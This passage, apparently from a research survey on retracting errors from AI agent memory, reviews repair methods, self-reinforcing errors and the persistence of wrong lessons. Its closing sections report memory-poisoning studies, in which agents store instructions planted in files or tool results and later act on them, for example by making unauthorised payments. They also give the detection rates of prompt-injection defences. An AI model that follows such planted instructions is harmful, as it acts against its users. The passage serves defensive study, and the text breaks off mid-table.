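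DeepSeek used about 100,000 tokens per run on extra model calls to choose the links, but this saved only 2,100 to 2,500 tokens of repair work. For short yes-or-no questions, recomputing everything would have used far fewer tokens. Choosing links might be worthwhile where a conclusion took hours of searching or tool use to reach, or where the program can log the links itself without a separate model call.

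### When is the repair guaranteed to work?

Chae and colleagues prove that certificates keep a store consistent under these conditions:

- The rules and the pattern of dependence stay fixed, with no loops.
- The agent works out each conclusion correctly from the entries it depends on.
- The links recorded for each conclusion include a certificate.
- After a correction, the system invalidates everything the links reach and recomputes it in order, sources first. It uses the current values of all the entries that each rule needs, including those with no recorded link, and records new certificates.

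After every correction, each stored conclusion then agrees with the current source facts, whatever order the corrections come in. The idea behind the proof is that if no links lead from a corrected fact to a conclusion, nothing in that conclusion's certificate has changed, so the certificate still forces the same answer. A conclusion can still be false, though, if it depends on a false source fact that hasn't been corrected yet.

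The condition that most visibly failed in the experiments was that the model work out its answers correctly. All 16 wrong entries that repair missed with Luna traced back to answers Luna had miscalculated when it wrote them. DeepSeek's choices included a certificate for at least 99.8% of the correctly derived conclusions, and the five omissions caused no missed repairs.

Certificates also save less when a conclusion has no redundant support. An average delivery time depends on every delivery, so its certificate must include them all. A supplier review that makes ten claims needs a certificate for each, and if the assistant stores the review as one block of text, a change to any of the ten affects the whole entry. Chae and colleagues leave free-form summaries to future work. An assistant that writes a lesson such as "Avoid Arden" in prose may also never have had an explicit rule from which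 to work out a certificate.

### Lookups in several steps

Questions that require several lookups have almost no redundancy. To say which country Arden's parent company is based in, the assistant has to find the parent company and then its location. If it stored the result of the first lookup and Arden has since changed owners, the second lookup starts from the wrong company.

Chae and colleagues tested this on MemoryAgentBench, using questions where the agent had stored an intermediate step before later facts arrived. When the step was still valid after those facts, keeping it made almost no difference to accuracy. The table shows accuracy when the later facts made the step wrong, with 37 or 38 questions in each row.

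| Order of the conflicting facts | Model | No step stored | Outdated step kept | Outdated step removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact, then real one | GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.1% | 55.3% | 92.1% |
| Invented fact, then real one | DeepSeek | 97.4% | 76.3% | 97.4% |
| Real fact, then invented one | GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.6% | 8.1% | 97.3% |
| Real fact, then invented one | DeepSeek | 100% | 5.4% | 100% |

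These losses are much larger than nine points. The first order is the more cautious test, because what the model learned in training favours the corrected answer. In the second order, its training favours the outdated step, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The comparison is rough because the two orders used partly different questions, but it suggests that an old conclusion is especially hard to overcome when the model's training also supports it.

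When a fact changed, the correct answer also changed for between 94% and 100% of the stored steps that depended on it. Nearly all the steps derived from the fact were therefore wrong, and there were few links to leave out. Repair with links chosen by DeepSeek came within two percentage points of repair with perfect links and took only slightly less work.

### Withdraw, rebuild, republish

MEMOREPAIR, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, takes the opposite approach by treating every derived entry as suspect. When the correction about Arden arrives, the system first blocks searches from returning the audit claim or anything derived from it, including "Avoid Arden" and the review, during the repair.

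It then decides how to replace each entry. It can rerun a calculation, have a model rewrite a summary or procedure from the evidence that remains, or retrain a skill that is stored in model weights. If none of these is possible, the entry stays withdrawn. Rebuilding takes effort, so the system gives each candidate i a value wᵢ and a cost cᵢ and chooses the set that maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if it rebuilds the entry and 0 if not, and λ sets how much cost matters. It may choose an entry only if it also rebuilds any withdrawn entries that the new version needs. Finally, it puts a replacement into service only if that replacement passes checks on its format, its behaviour or its agreement with the retained evidence, depending on the kind of entry.

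Zhao and colleagues compared this with six existing memory systems on records from ToolBench, which covers software tool use, and MemoryArena, which covers long tasks over many sessions. The table gives two percentages measured after corrections. Exposure is the share of affected entries that remained available, and stale use is the share of later actions that used invalidated information.

| System | ToolBench: exposure | ToolBench: stale use | MemoryArena: exposure | MemoryArena: stale use |
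|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep/Graphiti | 76.5 | 94.1 | 78.1 | 94.6 |
| A-MEM | 79.4 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 95.2 |
| Mem0 | 80.2 | 95.6 | 82.4 | 96.1 |
| MemR³ | 87.4 | 98.9 | 88.2 | 98.7 |
| TierMem | 88.6 | 99.5 | 89.8 | 99.4 |
| O-Mem | 88.9 | 99.6 | 90.1 | 99.6 |
| MEMOREPAIR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With deletions and changes to software tools included, exposure in the six systems ranged from 69.8% to 94.3%, and stale use ranged from 92.4% to 99.7%.

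MEMOREPAIR scores zero on both measures because it withdraws every entry that the links reach, and in these tests the links reached every affected entry. Deleting all the affected entries and rebuilding none also scores zero. The better test is how much useful memory each method restores. After corrections, MEMOREPAIR replaced 45.1% of the entries it considered rebuilding on ToolBench and 33.1% on MemoryArena. Attempting every possible repair replaced 48.8% and 35.6%. Across all the tests, MEMOREPAIR recovered 91% to 94% of what exhaustive repair did, using 57% to 76% of the resources.

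More than half of the candidates therefore never returned, even with exhaustive repair. Deletions on MemoryArena had the lowest replacement rate, 5.1%, because most affected records could not be rebuilt without the deleted source. The purchasing assistant might lose its whole supplier review because of one wrong line about Arden.

### Near-total exposure and a nine-point loss

Zhao and colleagues found that more than nine in ten later actions drew on invalidated information, while Chae and colleagues found that accuracy fell by nine points. These results are compatible because exposure and stale use are measured by where information came from, whether or not it is wrong. If "Avoid Arden" still holds because of late deliveries, it counts as exposed until the system withdraws it, and following it counts as stale use. In the simulations by Chae and colleagues, about three quarters of the derived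 entries were similarly harmless. Even when a wrong conclusion was in the context, the models usually had enough other evidence to reach the right answer.

The task score that Zhao and colleagues report doesn't measure whether tasks succeeded. They calculate it from the share of affected entries in each task that lacked a replacement or were still available in their old form. It fell by only 2.8 to 5.6 points when nobody repaired anything. By their formula, withdrawing every affected entry and rebuilding none lowers the score by one point for each percent of tasks that used such an entry. That policy lowered it by 2.0 to 4.5 points, so at most about one task in twenty used an affected entry. The stale-use figures evidently describe actions within that small group.

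One other experiment made both kinds of measurement on the same cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built what they call a truth maintenance system for agent memory and tested it on 100 small stores of six entries. In each store, a source supported a claim and the claim supported a decision, and then new evidence replaced the source. When the system passed the change along these links, the agent answered 3 of 300 questions wrongly. Without that step, the system flagged none of the affected claims and decisions, but wrong answers rose only to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

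The stores were so small that search gave the reader the correction 98.7% of the time. In an assistant with thousands of entries, search may well return "Avoid Arden" without the correction. The loss could then be closer to the 21 to 95 points seen in the multi-step lookups than to nine points.

The right measure depends on the reason for the repair. If a user asks an assistant to forget a door code, any surviving copy is a failure, even if the code is correct and no answer ever uses it. For a false claim, the number of wrong answers and actions matters more, and exposure counts only the opportunities for them.

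### Keeping conclusions that have other support

Withdrawing everything that depends on a false entry discards sound entries, but keeping any entry that still has some support can leave errors in place. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks that had failed because of a faulty memory. Their system was told which entries were faulty. It traced what depended on them, kept any step with at least one unaffected source, and reran the remaining steps that mattered for the answer.

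This fixed 85.3% of the failed tasks, while methods that changed only the memory store fixed at most 40.7%. But 26.6% of the fixed tasks failed again when the same request came in with the repaired store. Rerunning nearly every kind of step cut that to 7.1%, but took about four times as many model calls.

The test for surviving support required only one unaffected source and didn't check how much of the conclusion that source supported, so 141 of 143 derived entries passed. When Chae and colleagues applied the same test in their simulations, it repaired nothing, because every conclusion had at least one untouched source. "Avoid Arden" would pass if the assistant had cited Arden's price list alongside the audit.

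### When the links are missing

All these methods depend on provenance, and small gaps in it do disproportionate damage because repair can't reach anything beyond a missing link. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, MEMOREPAIR's exposure rose from zero to 17.7%, and removing 5% raised it to 61.8%. In simulations by Chae and colleagues, repair reached only 85% of the wrong entries when a tenth of the true links were missing. Adding false links was much safer, since repair still reached every wrong entry, though in the worst case it recomputed 18.1 entries per run instead of 10.0.

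The surest way to avoid gaps is to link each new entry to everything in the model's context when it wrote the entry. Ameur and colleagues do this in Linera, a system for deleting private data. Linera encrypts each entry with a key computed from the keys of the entries it is linked to. Destroying the source's key then makes every derived entry unreadable, without anyone having to find them. Linking each entry only to the three most similar items in the context still revealed the topic of 13 of the 71 planted secrets, while linking to everything revealed none.

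The price depends on how much the model reads before it writes. If an entry draws on f messages and someone deletes a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing the entry is

1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

When 1% of messages are deleted, an entry based on four messages has about a 4% chance of being lost, and the measured loss for notes written from four messages at a time was 3.8%. Session summaries that also drew on earlier summaries depended on 181.5 messages on average, and the same deletion destroyed 73.0% of them. Rewriting the lost summaries from the surviving messages restored the quality of the answers. An assistant that reads a month of notes before writing its supplier review would have to rebuild the review after almost any correction, so short notes on single suppliers would be much easier to repair.

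When a system's links are known to be incomplete, it can repair more than it needs to. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to tasks that are still running when the user changes an instruction. With complete records, its system redoes only the affected steps, which saved 41% to 56% of the model calls that a full restart would need. With partial records, it redoes everything after the earliest known conflict, or restarts the task if it can't identify a safe starting point.

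Shen, Toyoda and Leung, in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), argue that the missing control is a check on whether a fact is still valid when the system retrieves it, rather than provenance. All five memory systems they tested sometimes returned revoked facts, and a guard that checked the results before the agent saw them prevented unsafe actions. Such a guard would catch the old audit entry. But unless the system had traced "Avoid Arden" and the list of three other firms back to the audit, the guard would have no obvious reason to stop them, since neither carries a mark or contradicts the correction.

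Complete links wouldn't let an agent remove everything either. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted statements of 456 secrets and everything derived from them, but a model given the relevant surviving entries could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. They wrote the test conversations so that other messages implied each secret, which won't be true of most false claims. But an agent's own record can supply similar clues, such as the purchasing assistant's months without an order to Arden.

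### Messages, orders and other effects outside the store

The assistant's actions may have changed things that no memory system controls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's information, which the system can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which it can roll back only in part. The assistant may have told a manager that Arden failed its audit, signed a contract with a competitor or let a discount from Arden expire.

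Some actions have a compensating step, such as cancelling an order or refunding a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any policy authorising an action with outside effects should also specify the step that would undo it, but notes that nobody can unsend an email. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) likewise does not accept restoring a local file as proof that a disclosure has been undone. Yet only 27 of the 435 works reviewed in *Always-On Agents* offer any way to roll back.

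Delaying an action is easier than reversing it. REVISE holds back the effects of tool calls until it has checked that the information the calls relied on is still current. This works when a correction arrives within seconds or minutes, but the correction about Arden took months. By then, the best remedy is a record that links each message and order to the entries it was based on, so the assistant can at least list the people it misinformed and write to them. They may still distrust Arden after reading the correction, because the continued influence effect applies to them too.

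## When do an agent's own errors reinforce themselves?

An agent can strengthen its own errors without receiving any new false information. It can copy a false entry into new ones, as the purchasing assistant did when its monthly review repeated the advice about Arden. It can also act on the error and learn from the result. If it buys from three other firms for months and their deliveries arrive on time, its records will support a new rule to use those three firms. And it can avoid the evidence that would disprove the error, since Arden can't make a good delivery if it never receives an order.

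Errors are hard to correct for a different reason in each case. When the agent has copied an error, the correction is one entry among many false ones. When the agent has learned from its own actions, its records are accurate but support the wrong conclusion. When the error leads the agent to avoid something, a correction is less likely to arrive at all, because the agent has stopped collecting the evidence for it.

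### Copying errors into a store that only grows

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studied copying with a very simple agent. Its store starts with ten records about one topic, such as the quarterly revenue of an invented company. Some records give the true figure and the others give a figure with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, the program picks eight records at random, asks the model for the figure and adds the answer to the store, never deleting anything.

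Let n be the number of records in the store and f the fraction of them that are false, called the false share. The copy function γ(φ) is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the k records it retrieves are false. Averaging γ over the searches that could occur at false share f gives γ_eff(f), the probability that the next record will be false.

Before the next step, the store holds nf false records. Afterwards it holds nf + γ_eff(f) on average, out of n + 1. The expected change in the false share is therefore (γ_eff(f) − f) / (n + 1), which for a large store is close to the drift equation in the paper:

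df/dt = (γ_eff(f) − f) / n

The share of false records in memory tends to rise when the records an agent adds are false more often than those already there. As the memory grows, each new record changes that share less because it is a smaller fraction of the total.

### When can a rare error spread?

Suppose false records are rare and the model answers correctly whenever all the records it retrieves are true. The chance that a search returns one false record is about kf, and searches that return two are rare enough to ignore. The model copies a lone false record with probability γ(1/k), so the next record is false with probability of about kf × γ(1/k). This is larger than f when

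γ(1/k) > 1/k

The threshold is one over the number of records retrieved, which is 0.2 for five records and 0.125 for the eight in these experiments. It applies to the copy rate when exactly one retrieved record is false, and it assumes that the agent adds one record per step and removes none.

For example, suppose 2% of the purchasing assistant's entries are false and each search returns five. About one search in ten will include a false entry. If the assistant copies that entry 30% of the time, about 3% of new entries will be false, and the false share of memory will grow. At 10%, only about 1% of new entries will be false, and the share will shrink. Retrieving more entries lowers the copying rate at which the share starts to grow, because each false entry turns up in more searches. Retrieving more therefore helps only if the extra true entries reduce copying enough to offset this.

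### Clean runs and captured runs

The threshold gives little information about a store that is already mostly false. Chen and colleagues began their main experiment with nine out of ten records false, using five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model gave a false answer, by the number of false records among the eight retrieved. The last column counts the runs that ended in capture, with false records dominating the store. Qwen's cell for one false record is blank because it almost never retrieved exactly one.

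| Model | 1 false | 4 false | 6 false | 7 false | 8 false | Captured runs, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 30 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 31 |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 32 |
| Ministral 8B | 3% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 44 |

In the first 15 runs, which covered only three topics, eight ended fairly clean, with at most 31% of records false, and seven ended captured, with at least 51% false. In 220 further runs on new topics, captured runs far outnumbered clean ones, with 173 captured, 39 clean and eight in between. Intermediate results were rare in both sets. Across the 220 runs, an average of about 79% of records were false at the end, but only 18 runs finished within ten points of that figure.

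Two of Gemma's runs began by retrieving seven false records and one true one, but they ended very differently. In one, the model wrote the true figure first, went on to write it in 148 of 150 steps, and finished with 7% of the store false. In the other, it wrote the false figure first, repeated it 146 times, and finished with 99.4% false. In 12 of the original 15 runs, the direction in which the false share had moved by step 2 matched the outcome. Waiting until step 30 did not improve the prediction.

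The drift equation doesn't fully account for these outcomes. It predicts a decline from 90% for four of the five models, yet most of their runs ended in capture. Part of the mismatch may come from the equation's approximation that each retrieved record is an independent draw. Any eight records chosen from nine false ones and one true one must include at least seven false ones. With the measured copy rates, the chance that the first new record is false is 0.89 to 0.94 under the exact draw, compared with 0.80 to 0.93 under the approximation.

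A clean run does not mean that the model detected the error. The company and its revenue were invented, so the model had no basis for identifying the true figure. It may have chosen one number for an unrelated reason or because of the order of the records. In a related test on nine topics, all five models ended contaminated on the same four topics and clean on the other five, which suggests that the particular names and numbers strongly affected the results.

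A late correction would have little effect on a captured store of this kind. Suppose the store holds 159 false records and one true one, and someone adds the true figure as another plain record. A random search for eight records would return at least one of the two true records only about 10% of the time. When a true record appeared beside seven false ones, the models usually still repeated the falsehood, so only about one answer in a hundred would be right. A correction stating that the other records were wrong might do better, but the search would still have to return it.

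### Real facts and stronger models

Chen and colleagues also tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, with another real capital as the false answer. Each run started with one false record in ten. They predicted whether the false share would rise or fall by comparing the run's copy rate with 0.125. The prediction was right in 353 of 360 runs, compared with 39 of 40 in the invented world.

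That result is less impressive than it looks. Only about 19 of the 360 runs ended in capture, so a rule that always predicted a decline could have been right up to 341 times. The copy rates also came from the same runs whose direction they were used to predict, so the test is better evidence that the threshold describes those runs than that it can forecast new ones.

A model's prior knowledge makes a larger difference. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models copied the error 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. When 90% of the starting records were false, about 17% of Granite and Ministral's runs on capitals ended in capture, compared with 76% of their runs in the invented world. An agent's memory mostly holds things its model could not have learned in training, such as whether Arden passed an audit, so the invented world is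 probably the closer comparison.

More capable models were not safer in this test. In the invented-world runs that started at 90% false, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up captured in all 20 and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. Chen and colleagues had predicted a combined rate below half. Two models are too few to show a trend, and both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### What changes outside the experiment?

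One limit on applying this set-up to working agents is that its store never removes a record. Some deployed systems come close to this, such as the newer version of Mem0, which normally only adds entries, but many others update or delete them. If an agent can remove false records, the false share can fall in ways the equation doesn't cover. If it can remove true ones, the correct answer can disappear altogether, which cannot happen in a store that only grows.

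The experiments also started with planted false records, so the results show what can happen to an error once it is in the store, but not how often an agent makes one. Capture can occur even when most of the starting records are true. With Gemma, 10 of 20 runs that began with one false record in ten ended in capture. That is hard to reconcile with the 3% copy rate in the table and is another sign that averaging over topics hides large differences between them.

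The use of random retrieval matters most when applying these results to real agents, which usually search by similarity. When Chen and colleagues switched to an embedding search, capture fell from 53% to 3% for stores that started 10% false, and rose from 93% to 100% for stores that started 90% false. This seems to have happened because the search kept returning the same records. In a preliminary check, it returned the same eight records on 59 consecutive steps, so the agent apparently never reread most of what it wrote. The store then moved towards whichever answer those eight records favoured.

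Similarity search therefore doesn't always protect against self-reinforcing errors. The question contains no revenue figure, so its similarity to the stored entries can't distinguish the right figure from the wrong one, just as a question about Peter Sagan's team couldn't identify his current team. The purchasing assistant's search might also rank its newest summaries higher, or return different entries for each question, and this test covered neither case. Chen and colleagues also tried several ways to prevent capture, and found that verified records helped more when they came early.

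### Errors that survive rewriting

Some agents keep a single summary and rewrite it after every step. Copies can't pile up in such a memory, but each version is still based on the last one. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, write the update as

pₜ = f(g, pₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here f is the model that writes the summary (not a false share), g is the current subtask, pₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, aₜ₋₁ is the last action and oₜ is the new observation. The model uses pₜ₋₁ to write the next summary, so it can carry an error in pₜ₋₁ forward without making the same mistake again.

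In one recorded episode, the summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed the agent in the kitchen and the pot empty. The model corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot through several updates, despite further observations that it was empty. The location later became wrong again. The claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared from the summary, but the model never recorded that the pot was empty.

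This resembles a person who accepts one part of a correction and goes on using another. But Choi and colleagues chose this single episode after seeing the results, so it shows that such errors can happen, not how often. The paper's agents also used small models, with 2 or 3 billion parameters.

Choi and colleagues compared several extra training objectives for such agents. Training the model to predict a reward signal raised the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0, and training it to react less to altered summaries raised the score to 48.6. They did not measure whether either method made false claims less persistent. A model that relies less on its old summary might drop errors, but also facts it still needs.

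### How a deleted rule can come back

An agent's errors can reinforce themselves when a false rule in memory influences how the agent carries out a task, the agent saves a record of the task, and it later draws a new rule from that record. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this loop error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The new rule can repeat the old error even if the model never sees the old rule while writing the new one. Deleting the old rule therefore isn't enough to stop the loop, because the records of what the agent did while following it remain.

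If the purchasing assistant deletes "Avoid Arden" after the correction, its order history still shows months of purchases from three other firms. When it next looks for patterns, it may write "Order packaging from these three firms", which has the same effect. Every order in the history is genuine, so a check for false statements would find nothing wrong. It would help to note on each order that the assistant had excluded Arden because of a mistaken audit claim. This would be better than deleting the history, which would also remove accurate information about prices and delivery times.

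Wang and colleagues split the chance of this happening into three parts. Let q be the probability that a new rule comes from records made when a suspect rule was in the agent's context. Let α be the probability that the new rule is then suspect as well, and η the probability that the agent stores it. The chance that all three things happen is

q × α × η

If the values were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, 8% of attempts to write a rule would store a suspect rule with a suspect ancestor. A designer can lower this share by leaving out the affected records, which reduces q, or by checking new rules before storing them, which reduces η. The formula follows directly from the definitions, so it doesn't prove that errors reproduce in practice. A positive α doesn't show that suspect ancestors make new rules more likely to be suspect, because rules drawn from other records might be suspect just as often.

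The evidence from actual runs is also indirect. Wang and colleagues traced which stored rules were in context when each record was made, and found associations between earlier rules and the rules written later. They describe this as consistent with error reproduction and don't claim that the earlier rules caused the later ones. They labelled a rule suspect based on its association with later task results, not because anyone had found a false statement in it. A difficult type of task could therefore produce a suspect rule, poor results and another suspect rule without the first rule causing the second.

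A stronger test would plant a false rule in one copy of an agent, let that copy work for a while, delete the rule, and compare the new rules it writes with those of a copy that never had the false rule. Adding a third copy that keeps the rule would complete the design from the warehouse experiments.

### Should agents keep rules or discard them?

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, in which an agent keeps records of its tasks and their results but no rules drawn from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or has the model write advice that is discarded after the task. The advice may describe successful actions to imitate, set out a broader strategy or warn about past failures.

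To test the effect of discarding the advice, they compared this design with a version that saved the advice for later tasks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of new tasks completed by each version and by a standard agent with no memory from earlier tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | No memory | Advice kept | Advice discarded |
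|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Discarding the advice improved results in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. With Llama, the agent that kept the advice did about as well as it would have with no memory. Qwen did much better with memory whether or not the advice was kept, so saved rules aren't always harmful.

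In a broader comparison across three models and three sets of tasks, Anti-Persistence completed 59.9% of tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for an agent that kept only records, 49.0% for one that kept only rules and 49.3% for one that kept both. It also made the fewest model calls on average, partly because it sometimes used the records without writing any advice.

These gains don't show how much harm error reproduction does, because saved advice might also hurt by not suiting the next task, even if it was right when the agent wrote it. Anti-Persistence also doesn't fully break the loop, since temporary advice still shapes the records the agent keeps. Its clearer advantage for retraction is that it leaves fewer derived entries to repair. If the purchasing assistant worked this way, it would have no stored "Avoid Arden" advice to track down, although its order history would still be skewed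 towards the other firms.

### False explanations of failure

An agent can also draw the wrong lesson at the start and then repeat it. In Reflexion, a 2023 agent design, the agent writes a short explanation of what went wrong after each failed attempt at a task and reads it before trying again. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined public logs of Reflexion agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model already several years old.

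The logs covered 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 50 of which needed at least one of these reflections. In 16 of the 50, at least half of the agent's later reflections were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the task's object. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections on it discussed a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct instructions at every attempt.

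It is less clear how much these false reflections contributed to the failures. Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again, wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved only two within ten attempts. It solved both on the first try, whereas the runs with memory had taken seven and eight attempts, so the stored reflections probably delayed the agent on those two tasks. The other 14 remained unsolved without the reflections, which suggests that the model couldn't do those tasks reliably anyway.

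Even that comparison is uncertain. The results table lists 2 to 14 attempts needed to solve each of the 16 tasks with memory, but counts none of those tasks as solved. If the listed attempts succeeded, removing memory made the agent fail 14 tasks it had previously solved. The logs are therefore good evidence that false reflections can repeat, but weak evidence that they usually cause failure.

Better feedback made the reflections more accurate but did not help the agent solve many more tasks. In one test, a program pulled the failed actions out of the log and gave them to the model before it wrote its reflection. The right object appeared in 86% of reflections, but the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, the right object appeared in every reflection without this help, and the agent solved two tasks.

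The type of feedback may still affect how often agents get stuck. Dixit and colleagues found repeating reflections on 82% of the WebShop tasks they analysed, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. The figure was 17% for programming problems, where tests identify the case that failed. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. It fits the Arden case, where the assistant learns only that an order went badly and has to guess whether the supplier, the courier or its own instructions were at fault.

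### Lessons drawn from luck

A lesson can mislead even when the agent reports events correctly, because a good choice sometimes fails by chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 models and 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task offered two tools, and a log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

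In the central condition, a scripted agent picked the better tool, which failed with a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from this run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory method. In a fresh session, the same model saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one item from memory, then chose a tool for the next run.

The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson written from the failure, and 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant item replaced that lesson. Both groups had information about the failure and the same log, so the difference came from the lesson. The rate was also 0.4% when the lesson was written as if the better tool had succeeded.

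The lesson did more damage when the log included no statement that failures were independent one-off events. Its effect was 18.1 percentage points in the half of the tasks without this statement and 4.2 points in the half with it. Switching tools is easier to defend without the statement, since a recent failure might be a sign that the tool had broken. But the lesson gave the reader no new evidence of a fault.

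Lessons from lucky successes, where the worse tool happened to work, changed the next choice by only 0.2 points. The models had the log, which showed that the other tool was better, and praise for a lucky choice apparently wasn't enough to outweigh that evidence. After a failure, ReasoningBank instructs the writer to give recovery procedures, which may lead it to recommend a change even when none is needed.

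The effect varied widely between models. Six models (Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max) carried chance failures into the next decision, with effects of up to 35 points. For three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the test ruled out effects of ten points or more. Each model read its own lessons, so the differences could come from how the models write lessons or how they use them.

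Changing the writing instructions to have the model judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. A second version, which used the same instructions after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%. Because the second version made both changes at once, it isn't clear which mattered more.

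Nakayashiki tested one lesson that was read once, without a running memory loop. The reader could also check the lesson against a long, reliable log. The purchasing assistant might have only a few deliveries from each supplier, or it might retrieve the lesson without the delivery record. In either case, a chance failure could influence it more.

### Avoiding the evidence

A chance failure becomes harder to correct if it stops the agent from trying again. Dixit and colleagues repeat Du's warning that an agent will never retest an approach it has wrongly concluded always fails. None of these experiments measures how often this happens. A related problem did appear in Zhou and colleagues' tool-reversal test, where an agent that saved only successes kept choosing the old tool and never discovered the new one.

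An agent can more easily discover that it has trusted a bad supplier than that it has rejected a good one. If the purchasing assistant wrongly believed Arden was reliable, it would keep ordering, and bad deliveries would soon give it a reason to reconsider. If it wrongly believes Arden is unsafe, it places no orders and learns nothing more. If it dropped every supplier whose first delivery was late, it would permanently lose one in ten of the suppliers that deliver on time 90% of the time. It would also accept half of those that deliver on time only 50% of the time, but later orders would expose them. Over time, the errors left in its memory would mostly be unfair judgements of good suppliers.

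Copying and avoidance can also reinforce an error together. A system that counted each monthly repetition of "Avoid Arden" as confirmation would become more confident without getting any new evidence about Arden.

The selector in Anti-Persistence has a safeguard against rejecting options too soon. After an initial trial period, it gives a bonus to kinds of advice it has seldom tried on similar tasks, and it picks one at random about 10% of the time. A purchasing assistant can't place random orders with a firm that may have failed a safety audit, but it can look for evidence without buying anything. It could ask Arden for its current certificate or reread the inspection digest, which would show that the failed audit was Alder's.

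## How long do planted errors last, and how far do they spread?

A planted error can influence an agent for dozens of sessions, and the agent may copy it into new entries or pass it on to other agents. But most of the evidence comes from tests in which nobody tried to correct the error. Most answers returned to normal when researchers deleted the planted entries, but when a user only objected in conversation, the agents went back to following the stored entry.

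### From an outside document to a later action

Memory poisoning can happen during ordinary work, when an agent saves planted text from a web page, an email or a tool's output and later acts on it without checking where it came from. The agent's habits can then reinforce the planted error just as they reinforce accidental ones.

Dash and colleagues used MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases published in June 2026, to measure whether agents store planted instructions and later follow them. In each case, an agent does a routine task, such as summarising a file, and the material contains a planted instruction. After the session, a judge model checks whether the agent's memory contains the instruction or a paraphrase of it. The agent then receives a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the response follows the instruction. Dash and colleagues tested two agent programs,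 OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

The average rates across the two agents were 50.46% for storage and 41.05% for later influence. The second rate covers only cases where the agent had stored the instruction, so it is not the share of all attempts that succeeded. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the products gives an estimate of that share.

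| Agent | Instruction stored | Later influence, if stored | Later influence, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% | about 5% |
| HERMES | 66.67% | 64.70% | about 43% |

Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves information more readily and puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Saving information readily and loading it automatically help an agent remember useful things, but also make the agent easier to poison.

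### Why prompt injection defences miss much of it

Many defences against prompt injection, which places instructions in material that a model reads, look for text that resembles a command. Some planted memories contain commands, but others look like ordinary facts or records of past work. PromptArmor, the best of the four defences that Dash and colleagues tested, uses a 70-billion-parameter model to inspect the input. It caught 67.67% of the planted text and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of planted text with visible warning signs, such as an explicit instruction to remember something, but only 42.5% of planted text without them.

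The other three defences caught between 23% and 52% of the planted text, and two of them also flagged about half of the harmless examples. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning lowered its detection rate to 61.6%. Detection is difficult because a sentence like "Arden failed its safety audit" contains nothing suspicious. A detector would have to determine whether the claim was true or whether its source was entitled to make it, and rules about what an agent may store are better suited to that.

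### Planted text over many sessions

MPBench checks a single later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) follows planted text through sequences of up to 60 sessions. Its 155 sequences are made up of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task starts with a fresh context, so earlier sessions can affect it only through memory or through changes the agent made to files and accounts. The researchers plant text in one tool result, normally in the first session. They then record whether the memory system stored the text, whether later searches returned it, and whether the agent carried out the planted objective, such as making an unauthorised payment.

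The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that stayed within one kind of work. For the last column, another model had revised the planted text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Text stored | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, revised text |
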